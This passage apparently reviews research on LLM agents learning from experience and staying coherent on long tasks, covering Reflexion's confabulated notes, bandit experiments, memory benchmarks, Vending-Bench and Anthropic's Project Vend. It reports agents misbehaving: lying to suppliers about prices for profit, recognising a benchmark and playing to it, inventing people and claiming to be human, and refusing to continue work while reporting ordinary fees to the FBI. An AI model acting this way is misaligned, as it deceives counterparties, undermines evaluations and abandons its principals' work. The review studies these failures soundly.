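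The researchers counted a note as confabulated if it did not name the object the task was about. By this test, all 121 notes from the 16 stuck tasks were confabulated. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave. The prompt for every attempt included the correct task.

Confabulation can stop an agent from learning. The household environment reports only that the attempt failed, so the model has to guess why. It writes its guess as a confident statement, which the software puts in the next prompt. The agent acts on it, fails again, and writes another note with the first one still in the prompt. The agent is using its context, which contains its own mistake, but this looks like weak in-context learning because the agent gains nothing from experience. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar effect when planted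 errors in a running total led to new errors.

To test whether the notes caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again and erased all notes before each attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts now took one each. The other 14 remained unsolved after ten attempts, so for most of the tasks bad notes were at most part of the cause.

Their main remedy makes it harder for the model to invent a cause. A program searches the record for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" and for actions repeated in a loop. It lists these failures, along with the task, in the request for the next note.

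| Condition | Notes naming the right object | Repetition rate | Stuck tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes, gpt-3.5-turbo | 0% | 0.64 | 0 of 16 (disputed) |
| No notes | – | – | 2 of 16 |
| Notes that must quote a failed step | – | – | 2 of 16 |
| Failures extracted by program | 86% | 0.10 | 3 of 16 |
| Original method, gpt-4o-mini | 100% | 0.53 | 2 of 16 |

The remedy made the notes much more accurate and less repetitive, although some of the rise to 86% must come from restating the task in the request. With it, the agent solved only one more task than it did with its notes erased, again one involving a mug and a desk lamp. The agent had kept following its old notes to places from a different room layout, and the list of failed actions led it to look for another lamp. The newer model gpt-4o-mini named the right object in every note without any remedy and still solved only two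 tasks, so an accurate note is not enough when the agent can't carry out the plan.

The "0 of 16" in the first row is doubtful, because the same table in the paper lists 12 of these tasks as solved within two to nine attempts in the original logs. If that is correct, the agent did better with its confabulated notes than with any of the remedies, and the old logs and the new runs may not be comparable. The researchers might also have matched some of the old notes to the wrong tasks, which would explain why none of them named the right object. The two tasks that became easy without notes are therefore only suggestive evidence that the notes did harm.

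Differences between kinds of tasks support the idea that vague feedback encourages false notes, though the tasks differ in other ways too. Memory froze in 32% of the household tasks that needed notes and in 82% of the online shopping tasks, where the agent learned only whether it had failed. It froze in 17% of the programming problems, where a failed test shows which input gave the wrong result. On the four frozen programming problems, using a program to extract the failed test cut the repetition rate from 0.59 to 0.44, but the agent still solved two of the four.

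### Knowing the right action without taking it

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) studied why a model may fail to act on information it has. It used bandit problems, which reduce learning from experience to one repeated choice. An agent faces ten buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own fixed average. The agent has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. It has to try enough buttons to find a good one without wasting too many presses on bad ones. The prompt lists every earlier press and its reward.

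The researchers found three faults in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The first was greediness, in which the models settled too early on the best button they had found. The two larger models tried about 6.5 of the ten buttons and the smallest tried four, and they tried few new ones after the tenth press. When the models could not reason before choosing, they tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

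Another fault, frequency bias, was severe only in the smallest model. When the researchers filled the history with up to 100 repetitions of one button, the smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, however low its reward, while the largest did so 14% of the time.

The last fault was a gap between knowing and doing. The researchers asked the largest model to work out a standard rule for such problems, the upper confidence bound, and then act on it. In its usual form, the rule gives button $a$ the score

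$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the button's average reward so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the agent has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. The second term is a bonus for buttons the agent knows little about. After 20 presses, a button with an average of 0.6 over 16 presses scores about 1.2, and a button that paid 0.4 on its only press scores about 2.8, so the agent should press the second one. An untried button has an unlimited bonus and always comes first.

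The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when they did, the model pressed that button in only about a quarter of cases. In 64% of cases, it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning. This was a form of outcome training: the models wrote their own reasoning and chose a button, and the reward was the payoff. Both models' total payoffs improved. The share of buttons the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points. When the history repeated one button no more than ten times, the model's rate of choosing the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, but its bias toward that button remained strong after many repetitions. In tic-tac-toe, the model nearly always lost to a strong search program before similar training and drew with it afterward.

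Reinforcement learning worked better when it rewarded exploration. Giving the agent an extra point for each new button it tried raised the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%. Simpler methods also did well. When the software made the agent try every button once, its later choices were close to the best possible. After imitation training on 32,000 runs of the upper confidence bound rule, the smallest model did as well as the rule. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) also describes earlier reinforcement learning on bandits as helpful but weaker than imitation on problems like those in training. Imitation has the advantage on bandits because a good rule already exists to copy, which is seldom true of an unfamiliar job.

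### Storing lessons or complete records

Several newer methods store more experience than Reflexion, which keeps only a few notes. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the model judges whether each finished task succeeded or failed and writes several short lessons, each with a title and a description. For each new task, the software finds the lessons from the most similar past tasks and adds them to the prompt.

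This raised three models' success rates on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points. It also raised the share of software bugs that two models fixed in SWE-bench Verified, by 3.4 and 4.6 points. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well.

The model's judgments of its own success were right 72.7% of the time, but raising their accuracy to 90% in a simulation made little difference. The household agents, by contrast, got stuck. A false lesson probably does less harm in a large store, where it is one of many, than in Reflexion, which gives the agent the same few notes at every attempt.

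A model that keeps rewriting a long summary of its experience loses details with each revision, which *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) calls context collapse. In the paper's method, the model instead keeps a "playbook" of separate entries, which it adds to and edits individually. This improved results over strong existing methods by 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial tasks.

WebArena's websites resemble ones that models know from pretraining, so a better score there doesn't prove that a model learned something new. To avoid this problem, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games for *Learn2Play Bench* with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work doesn't. To do well, a model has to override its expectations using only what happened in earlier rounds.

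Each model played each game for five or ten rounds, in three separate trials. The scores below are percentages of a reference score close to the best possible. "Gain" is the rise in points from the first few rounds to the last few.

| What carries over between rounds | Kimi K3, average | Kimi K3, gain | Claude Opus 5, average | Claude Opus 5, gain | GPT-5 mini, average | GPT-5 mini, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
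| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 | 30.5 | −0.1 |
| Reflexion notes | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 | 34.4 | +3.6 |
| ReasoningBank lessons | 40.1 | +8.3 | 45.3 | +12.3 | 32.5 | −0.4 |
| Complete record of past rounds | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 | 37.3 | +5.9 |
| OpenCode, a general coding agent | 50.2 | +17.1 | 53.8 | +21.3 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

The two stronger models clearly learned from their own attempts. For Kimi K3 and GPT-5 mini, the complete record worked better than either kind of summary, while for Opus 5 all three worked about equally well. In ReasoningBank's own tests, lessons had worked better than stored records of past tasks. The difference may lie in the tasks, since the record of an old task contains many distractors when every task is new but has useful details when the same game returns.

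One case shows how a summary can do harm even with a strong model. In a game about combining gems, Opus 5 used EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after each round. The agent tried to combine a jade with an opal and got worthless slag. Its instructions for a later round ruled out every combination of that level or higher, including ones it had never tried, so it never collected the evidence that would have refuted this rule. Its score stayed at 83 out of a possible 791 for the last three rounds. Li and colleagues caution that a single case doesn't show that summarising explains the overall differences.

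Keeping the full record does not fully prevent such errors either. In OpenCode, which keeps earlier rounds available, Opus 5 also concluded from one failed combination that it should "never combine tier-3 gems" and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points.

These larger models can also fail to act on what they know. In a game about a haunted inn, Opus 5 correctly stated which guests could not safely stay in which rooms, but then filled the rooms one at a time and left no safe room for the last guest. Afterwards it correctly noted that it needed to reserve rooms in advance, and the note helped it do so in the next round.

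Greediness also persists. In games that stay the same from round to round, consecutive rounds by agents using Opus 5 had an average similarity of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for the best human players. After a round that went worse than the one before, these humans set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, and the agents did so 22% of the time. The humans were the top three of 21 to 30 students in each game. The average student's best score was 43.6, well below that of most of the agents.

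The scaffold mattered at least as much as the form of the notes. OpenCode lets the model decide when to review old feedback or run a calculation, while the other methods follow fixed steps. Opus 5 did better still in Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold, where it averaged 62.3 and gained 27.1 points. GPT-5 mini gained more in OpenCode than with any kind of notes but had a much lower average score, so a flexible scaffold seems to work well only when the model is able to use it.

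### Changing the weights during use

An agent can also learn by changing the model itself. *Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026) describes both kinds of learning with one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ stands for the model's weights, $s_n$ for everything the scaffold stores, $e_n$ for the latest experience, and $U_n$ for the procedure that learns from it. Reflexion, ReasoningBank and the playbook method change only $s_n$.

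Some methods train the model to make better use of what it has stored. According to *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026), SkillRL and D2Skill improve the model and its collection of reusable experience together. Other methods change the model's weights while the agent works. Li and colleagues describe one such method, TT-SI, which generates training examples from cases where the agent is uncertain and fine-tunes the agent on them.

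A clear advantage of training is that it can change how a model acts on what it knows. The bandit experiments are evidence of this, though the models in them were trained before use. But updating weights also carries the risks of any fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues found that teaching a model new facts can damage its memory of similar old ones. A developer can also delete a false note far more easily than a false lesson spread across billions of weights. The gains reported for ReasoningBank and the playbook method, and the results on *Learn2Play Bench* and *Continual Learning Exam*, all come from models with fixed weights, so they can't show whether updating the weights would work better.

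### Measuring improvement over a series of tasks

An agent's score can rise over a series of tasks for reasons other than learning, such as easier tasks or extra attempts. The most direct control is to run the same series with the agent's memory switched off. *PAST-Bench* (2026) does this for personal assistants, with 204 tasks in 26 scenarios. Across seven models and four scaffolds, stored experience improved performance, but unevenly. Among agents with equal gains, there was more evidence for some than for others that the gains came from using memory as intended.

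*Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks based on realistic professional work, each with five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, an engineer's assistant first lists the bug fixes that an old chip design lacks, then must reuse the list to diagnose a fault, write patches and warn customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of all levels with one submission per level. It passed 47.7% when it could revise failed work after learning which category of requirement it had missed, and finished all five levels in 28 tasks.

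Unreached levels count as failures, which makes the later levels look harder than they were. With revision allowed, Opus 5 passed 86% of the first levels, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the later levels it reached. These figures don't show whether it was learning, because later levels have more requirements and it reached them only on tasks that had gone well up to then. The CLE Team acknowledges that isolating the value of retained knowledge would require resetting the agent's memory before each task and comparing the results.

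An agent may also improve without understanding why, or answer correctly from knowledge it already had. In *AstronautBench*, Yu and Tian (2026) check for this in a simulated world that the agent explores over eight episodes. After each episode, they record how far the agent got and ask it 164 questions about the world. The agent must support every answer by citing moments from its recorded play. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, progress, correct answers and supported answers did not rise and fall together. A correct answer with no supporting evidence could be a lucky guess, and an agent that stored it as a fact would add a confabulation, even if a harmless one, to its notes.

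No one appears to have run a matched comparison of base and tuned models on any of these benchmarks. *Learn2Play Bench*, *Continual Learning Exam* and *AstronautBench* test finished assistants, and the "base models" in *PAST-Bench* are probably just the models that the agents run on. Such a comparison would be hard to set up, since a base model may not keep to the command format long enough to finish a task. The closest evidence comes from the bandit study, which tested the same small models before and after outcome training. After training, they explored more but still did worse than a simple rule.

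## Running a business for months

When an agent runs a business for months, its mistakes can affect later results, whereas in a series of separate tasks it starts fresh each time. For example, if the agent forgets an order in March, it can still be losing sales in April.

Backlund and Petersson (2025), who founded the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, tested models on a simulated business of this kind in *Vending-Bench*. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It searches the web for products, emails wholesalers, pays for orders and waits a few days for delivery. It instructs a second agent, which stands in for an on-site worker, to fill the machine, set prices and collect cash. GPT-4o uses real information about the wholesalers to write their replies. It also gives each product a reference price, a normal sales level and a price elasticity, which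 determines how fast sales fall as the price rises.

Each step is easy, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. The model sees only the last 30,000 tokens at any time, so most of that total is history that it rereads at each step. Dropping the oldest text is called context trimming. To keep information for longer, the agent has to write it in a scratchpad, a table of named entries or a searchable database.

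The score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold stock. Each model had five runs.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Days until sales stopped (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
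| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

The person had no practice, played once for five hours, and was still making sales when the session ended on day 67. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked its stock, calculated average daily sales and noticed that weekends were busier. But only three of its five runs made money, and in one it sold nothing. It also wrote long daily summaries that it never read.

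### A run that fell apart

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days and went wrong as follows:

1. The agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived. When it told the second agent to fill the machine, the second agent reported errors because there was nothing to put in it.
2. The agent also misread the rules. A run ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row, but it acted as if ten days without a sale would end the run.
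3. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to "executives" about an imminent collapse, and announced that the business had closed.
4. The $2 fee continued, since nothing had really closed. The agent reported the charges to the FBI as a computer crime.
5. An automatic message kept telling it to continue. It refused, writing that the business was dead and that the FBI now held its assets. Later replies declared the business physically impossible, and the last one, after more than 1,000 messages, was empty.

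By its own count, the agent still had $476 when it gave up. It could have fixed the original problem by waiting for the delivery email or checking the storage again later. Each fact it invented made the next seem more plausible. Once its history included the claim that the business had closed, an ordinary fee looked like theft. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found with running totals, although nobody has edited the agent's history to test whether the same effect occurred here.

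The same mistake about deliveries derailed several other models in different ways. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its money left. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked for a delivery only once, before the goods arrived, then accused the supplier of keeping them and eventually gave the supplier one second's notice of legal action.

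Some runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed and then produced little of use for more than 800 messages. It had access to an old email the whole time, and it eventually used the email's date to work out that its goods had arrived. It then started selling again.

### Whether a full context window caused the failures

The agents' failures do not seem to result from their prompts becoming too long. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's 30,000-token window filled up with the day its sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its window filled up.

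That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its context window until day 111. Across the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even this higher correlation would not show that a full window causes failure, since a model that lets days pass quickly will reach both points on a later day.

The gaps in time are more convincing, because several models failed weeks after the prompt had stopped growing. If its growth were the cause, they should have failed while it was growing. The prompt was also limited to 30,000 tokens, far below the 100,000 to 2 million that these models could accept. Growing prompt length therefore cannot have been the only cause of the failures.

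An agent in Vending-Bench can still forget. After the window fills up, trimming removes old messages, and the agent loses any order or rule it has not written down. In their survey *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues separate three things that researchers often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can read at once, and whether a system keeps information for later. Vending-Bench combines a long task with a short window, so the agent depends heavily on its notes.

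The result doesn't rule out distraction either. When Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, it did worse with longer windows. A shorter window may have helped by removing irrelevant or mistaken messages, as trimming did in the running-total task. The agents with the shortest window did not use their notes noticeably more to compensate. This comparison covers one fairly weak model with five runs per setting, so it doesn't establish a best window size.

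### A simulated year with newer models

A run of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The benchmark scores agents only on their final bank balance. Suppliers may now overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Andon Labs also clarified the scoring rules and gave agents better notes and reminders.

The table combines September results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) with two newer ones from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from November.

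| Model | Reported in | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.3 | September | $35 |

According to Andon Labs, the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year. In the first version, all models used their tools much less after about 120 days.

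A rough check using the margins on the leaderboard also rules out a run that ended with nothing for each of the top ten models. For example, GPT-6 Astra's average over five runs has a margin of $1,074. If one of those runs had ended with nothing, the margin would be at least about $3,900, even if it is a standard error, the smaller of the usual measures of spread. The check can't rule out a run that went off course for a few weeks and recovered. Weaker models still fail badly. Grok 4.3, for example, lost nearly all of its $500 on average.

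Smaller errors of memory remain common. Andon Labs writes that models "misremember prices all the time", so it counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the price up deliberately. In one case that met this test, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, whereas GPT-6 Astra earned more without lying. An agent coherent enough to run a business for a year can therefore still give false information, sometimes to make money.

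新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and recalled details from the original paper, such as the price elasticities. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Unlike the false belief about the delivery, its suspicion was largely correct, since suppliers in the simulation do cheat and go bankrupt. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the low score. The model also bargained poorly and had trouble remembering what it needed.

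Even the best agents earn far less than they could. A good strategy should make more than $60,000 in the year, nearly four times the top score, so running the business well takes more than avoiding a collapse.

### A real shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar test with real goods and customers. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It chose products, set prices and talked over Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs stocked the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, also played the wholesaler. Claudius kept notes, such as balances and expected cash flow, because the full history would not fit in its context window.

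The shop lost money. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. After an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

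On March 31, 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah", a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. It threatened to find another company when a real employee corrected it. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

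Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with security, also invented, in which it learned that someone had, as a joke, modified it to believe it was a person. It gave employees this explanation and went back to normal work. Correction from staff had not ended the episode, which stopped only after Claudius confabulated a reason for its behavior.

Anthropic does not know what caused this. The instructions said that Claudius was a digital agent, but they also called it the owner of the business and gave it a name, an email address and a home office. Most text about business owners with those things describes humans. If the model was continuing the role of a shop owner, its claims about signing a contract and wearing a blazer would fit that role, much as OpenAI's o3 claimed to own a laptop. This is only a possible explanation for a single event.

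### Better models, tools and oversight

Later phases of the project replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's second post on *Project Vend*, from December 2025, reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Several other things changed too:

- Claudius got software for tracking customers and orders, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item.
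- It could use a web browser to compare suppliers, set itself reminders, and collect payment before placing an order.
- New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.
- A second agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and similar goods, many of which made a decent profit.
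- Another agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive, with the job of setting targets and approving financial decisions.

Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes. They reduced confabulation because Claudius had to look up prices that it would otherwise have made up.

The chief executive, Cash, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence", until firmer instructions reduced this. Both ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses, so Cash was a poor check on the other agent. Clothius may have done better because it had a separate job.

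Claudius remained easy to mislead. It was about to agree to a contract for future delivery of onions when an employee told it that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted and announced that a man named Mihir was now the chief executive. Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try the earlier and later setups. Futurism reports that a version with two agents spent its $1,000 starting balance on purchases including a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

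Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training the model to be helpful, which leads it to act like a friend of its customers instead of a business. If so, style tuning made this long task harder. But the project didn't test this, because it had no version of the model without that training.

### How much comes from the scaffold

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions gradually and in overlapping steps, so it is impossible to tell from the shop's accounts how much each change contributed. Customer behavior also changed, as employees eventually tired of asking for discounts.

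*Vending-Bench 2* better separates the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, because it gives every model the same task and tools. Grok 4.3 averaged $35, Grok 4.5 $3,887, Grok 4.6 $9,047 and Grok 4.7 $10,537. A better scaffold can't explain that rise, though the newer models probably differ in both pretraining and post-training.

Chen and colleagues report that the same model can complete measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold, and that the scaffold is often what limits an agent. They consider it an open question how much the model and the scaffold each contribute. The answer may depend on the model. An inventory list that shows the cost of each item helps a model that would otherwise guess, but adds little for one that always looks it up.

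Agents have since run real businesses with mixed results, but these results are weak evidence about coherence. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that an agent-run café in Stockholm started well. By September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) had relayed a report of an AI-run shop with no customers and mounting losses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent and run their own online businesses. In one snapshot, 15 of them had made a total of 12 sales, and each had lost between $18 and $503. A new business can lose money because of its location, product or start-up costs, even if its manager never forgets anything. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes another vending benchmark, similarly notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

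### Thousands of runs sorted by cause

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, published in April 2026, looks for causes more systematically. Its benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and the movement of simulated objects. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude.

They measure a task's length by $H^*$, the smallest number of useful actions that could complete it. An agent that repeats one failed action fifty times is therefore not doing a long task. To make a task longer, the researchers either insert necessary steps between existing ones or combine several tasks. If $s$ tasks need $H_1^*, \ldots, H_s^*$ actions on their own, the combined task needs

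$$H^*(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} H_i^* + \varepsilon(s)$$

where $\varepsilon(s)$ is the extra work of coordinating them, such as checking that one job has not undone another.

A language model then assigns each failed run to one or more of seven categories:

- The agent does not notice that its surroundings have changed.
- It misunderstands an instruction, or the instruction is unclear.
- It makes a false assumption.
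- It plans badly, for example by deleting a database backup before it has finished copying the data.
- It lets earlier mistakes build up.
- It runs into the limits of its memory.
- It loses track of a requirement, which the paper calls catastrophic forgetting (not the kind that fine-tuning causes).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure with the vending machine would fit at least two of these, a false assumption and a build-up of earlier mistakes.

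As tasks grew longer, planning and memory errors became the main causes of failure. Success could also drop suddenly. For example, an agent that reliably moved one colored cube might fail completely when it had to make three moves in a row.

The researchers checked the sorting on 40 runs with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.61 between human judges and 0.84 between the humans and the model. That is good agreement, but 40 runs is a small sample for seven overlapping categories.

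The way the tasks were lengthened may also explain part of the shift. Adding steps and combining jobs requires more planning and adds requirements to remember, so there are more chances to plan badly or forget a requirement. A long but repetitive task, such as restocking a machine every few days, might produce a different mix of errors.

The researchers conclude that larger or better models alone won't be enough, and that agents need better methods for planning, memory and control. *Vending-Bench 2* provides evidence against a strong version of this claim, since newer models did much better with the same tools. A weaker version could still be true, because even the best agents fall far short of a good strategy.

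### How long a task models can complete

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can finish. Its researchers record how long skilled people take over each task, then fit a curve to the model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds in 50% of attempts. Both $t$ and $h$ are measured in human working time, since a model may work much faster.

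A model with an eight-hour horizon may still be too unreliable to trust with a day's work. If $\beta$ were 0.6, it would reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 1.6 hours.

METR's measurements are the main evidence against a pessimistic view of long tasks. According to Chen and colleagues, the time horizon, or the length of task that models can complete, has grown roughly exponentially across recent generations of models. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This could not happen if a fixed error rate made every long task fail, so either the error rate is falling or agents are getting better at repairing their mistakes.

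Chen and colleagues also caution that tasks may not be comparable across generations of models, and that benchmark results may not carry over to messier work. One recent test supports the second point. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Why longer tasks fail more

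The simplest explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks is that a longer task offers more chances to make a fatal mistake. But when researchers fit failure rates to agents' results, the rate tends to fall as a task goes on. Agents may become more reliable as they work, or hard tasks may end in failure early, so that the runs still going are mostly on easier tasks.

A constant error rate also can't explain why horizons differ so much between fields, or why an agent that has made one mistake may make many more. Self-conditioning better explains the repeated mistakes. A related explanation is that long runs differ from most training data, since developers have more short tasks to train on than long ones, and a prompt full of a model's own output looks unlike most pretraining text. The derailed vending runs fit both explanations. The steady tool use of newer models suggests that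 the problem can be fixed, but doesn't show which change fixed it.

Another explanation is that longer tasks have less clear goals. A one-minute task might be to write one function, which a program can check. A month-long project involves finding out what people want and writing code that others can maintain. Success then depends on judgment, which is hard to grade and therefore hard to reward in outcome training. This could help explain why models do well on benchmarks but still fall short of Epoch AI's standard.

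But unclear goals can't be the whole explanation. In the first Vending-Bench, the goal was profit and the steps were easy, yet every model had runs that failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread the rule for ending a run, but only after making a mistake about a delivery. Project Vend also had a clear written goal, but customers kept asking for things that conflicted with it, and the model tended to agree.

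Long tasks may also require more specialised knowledge. METR chooses long tasks that people can't simply split into short ones, and many involve fields such as cryptography or machine learning. The need for specialised knowledge may affect some of METR's results, but restocking a vending machine requires little of it.

Managing time and effort is a more plausible difficulty in a business. An agent has to decide when to check its notes, when to stop pursuing a problem and how much money to risk. Several early agents simply let days pass. GPT-4o mini sold no more without the daily fee, and it seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. Claude 3.5 Haiku put its effort into legal threats when checking the storage again would have been enough. Reminders and required checks can make some of these decisions for the agent, as they did in Anthropic's shop. Anthropic has also suggested reinforcement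 learning that rewards sound business decisions, but did not try it in the later phases of the project.
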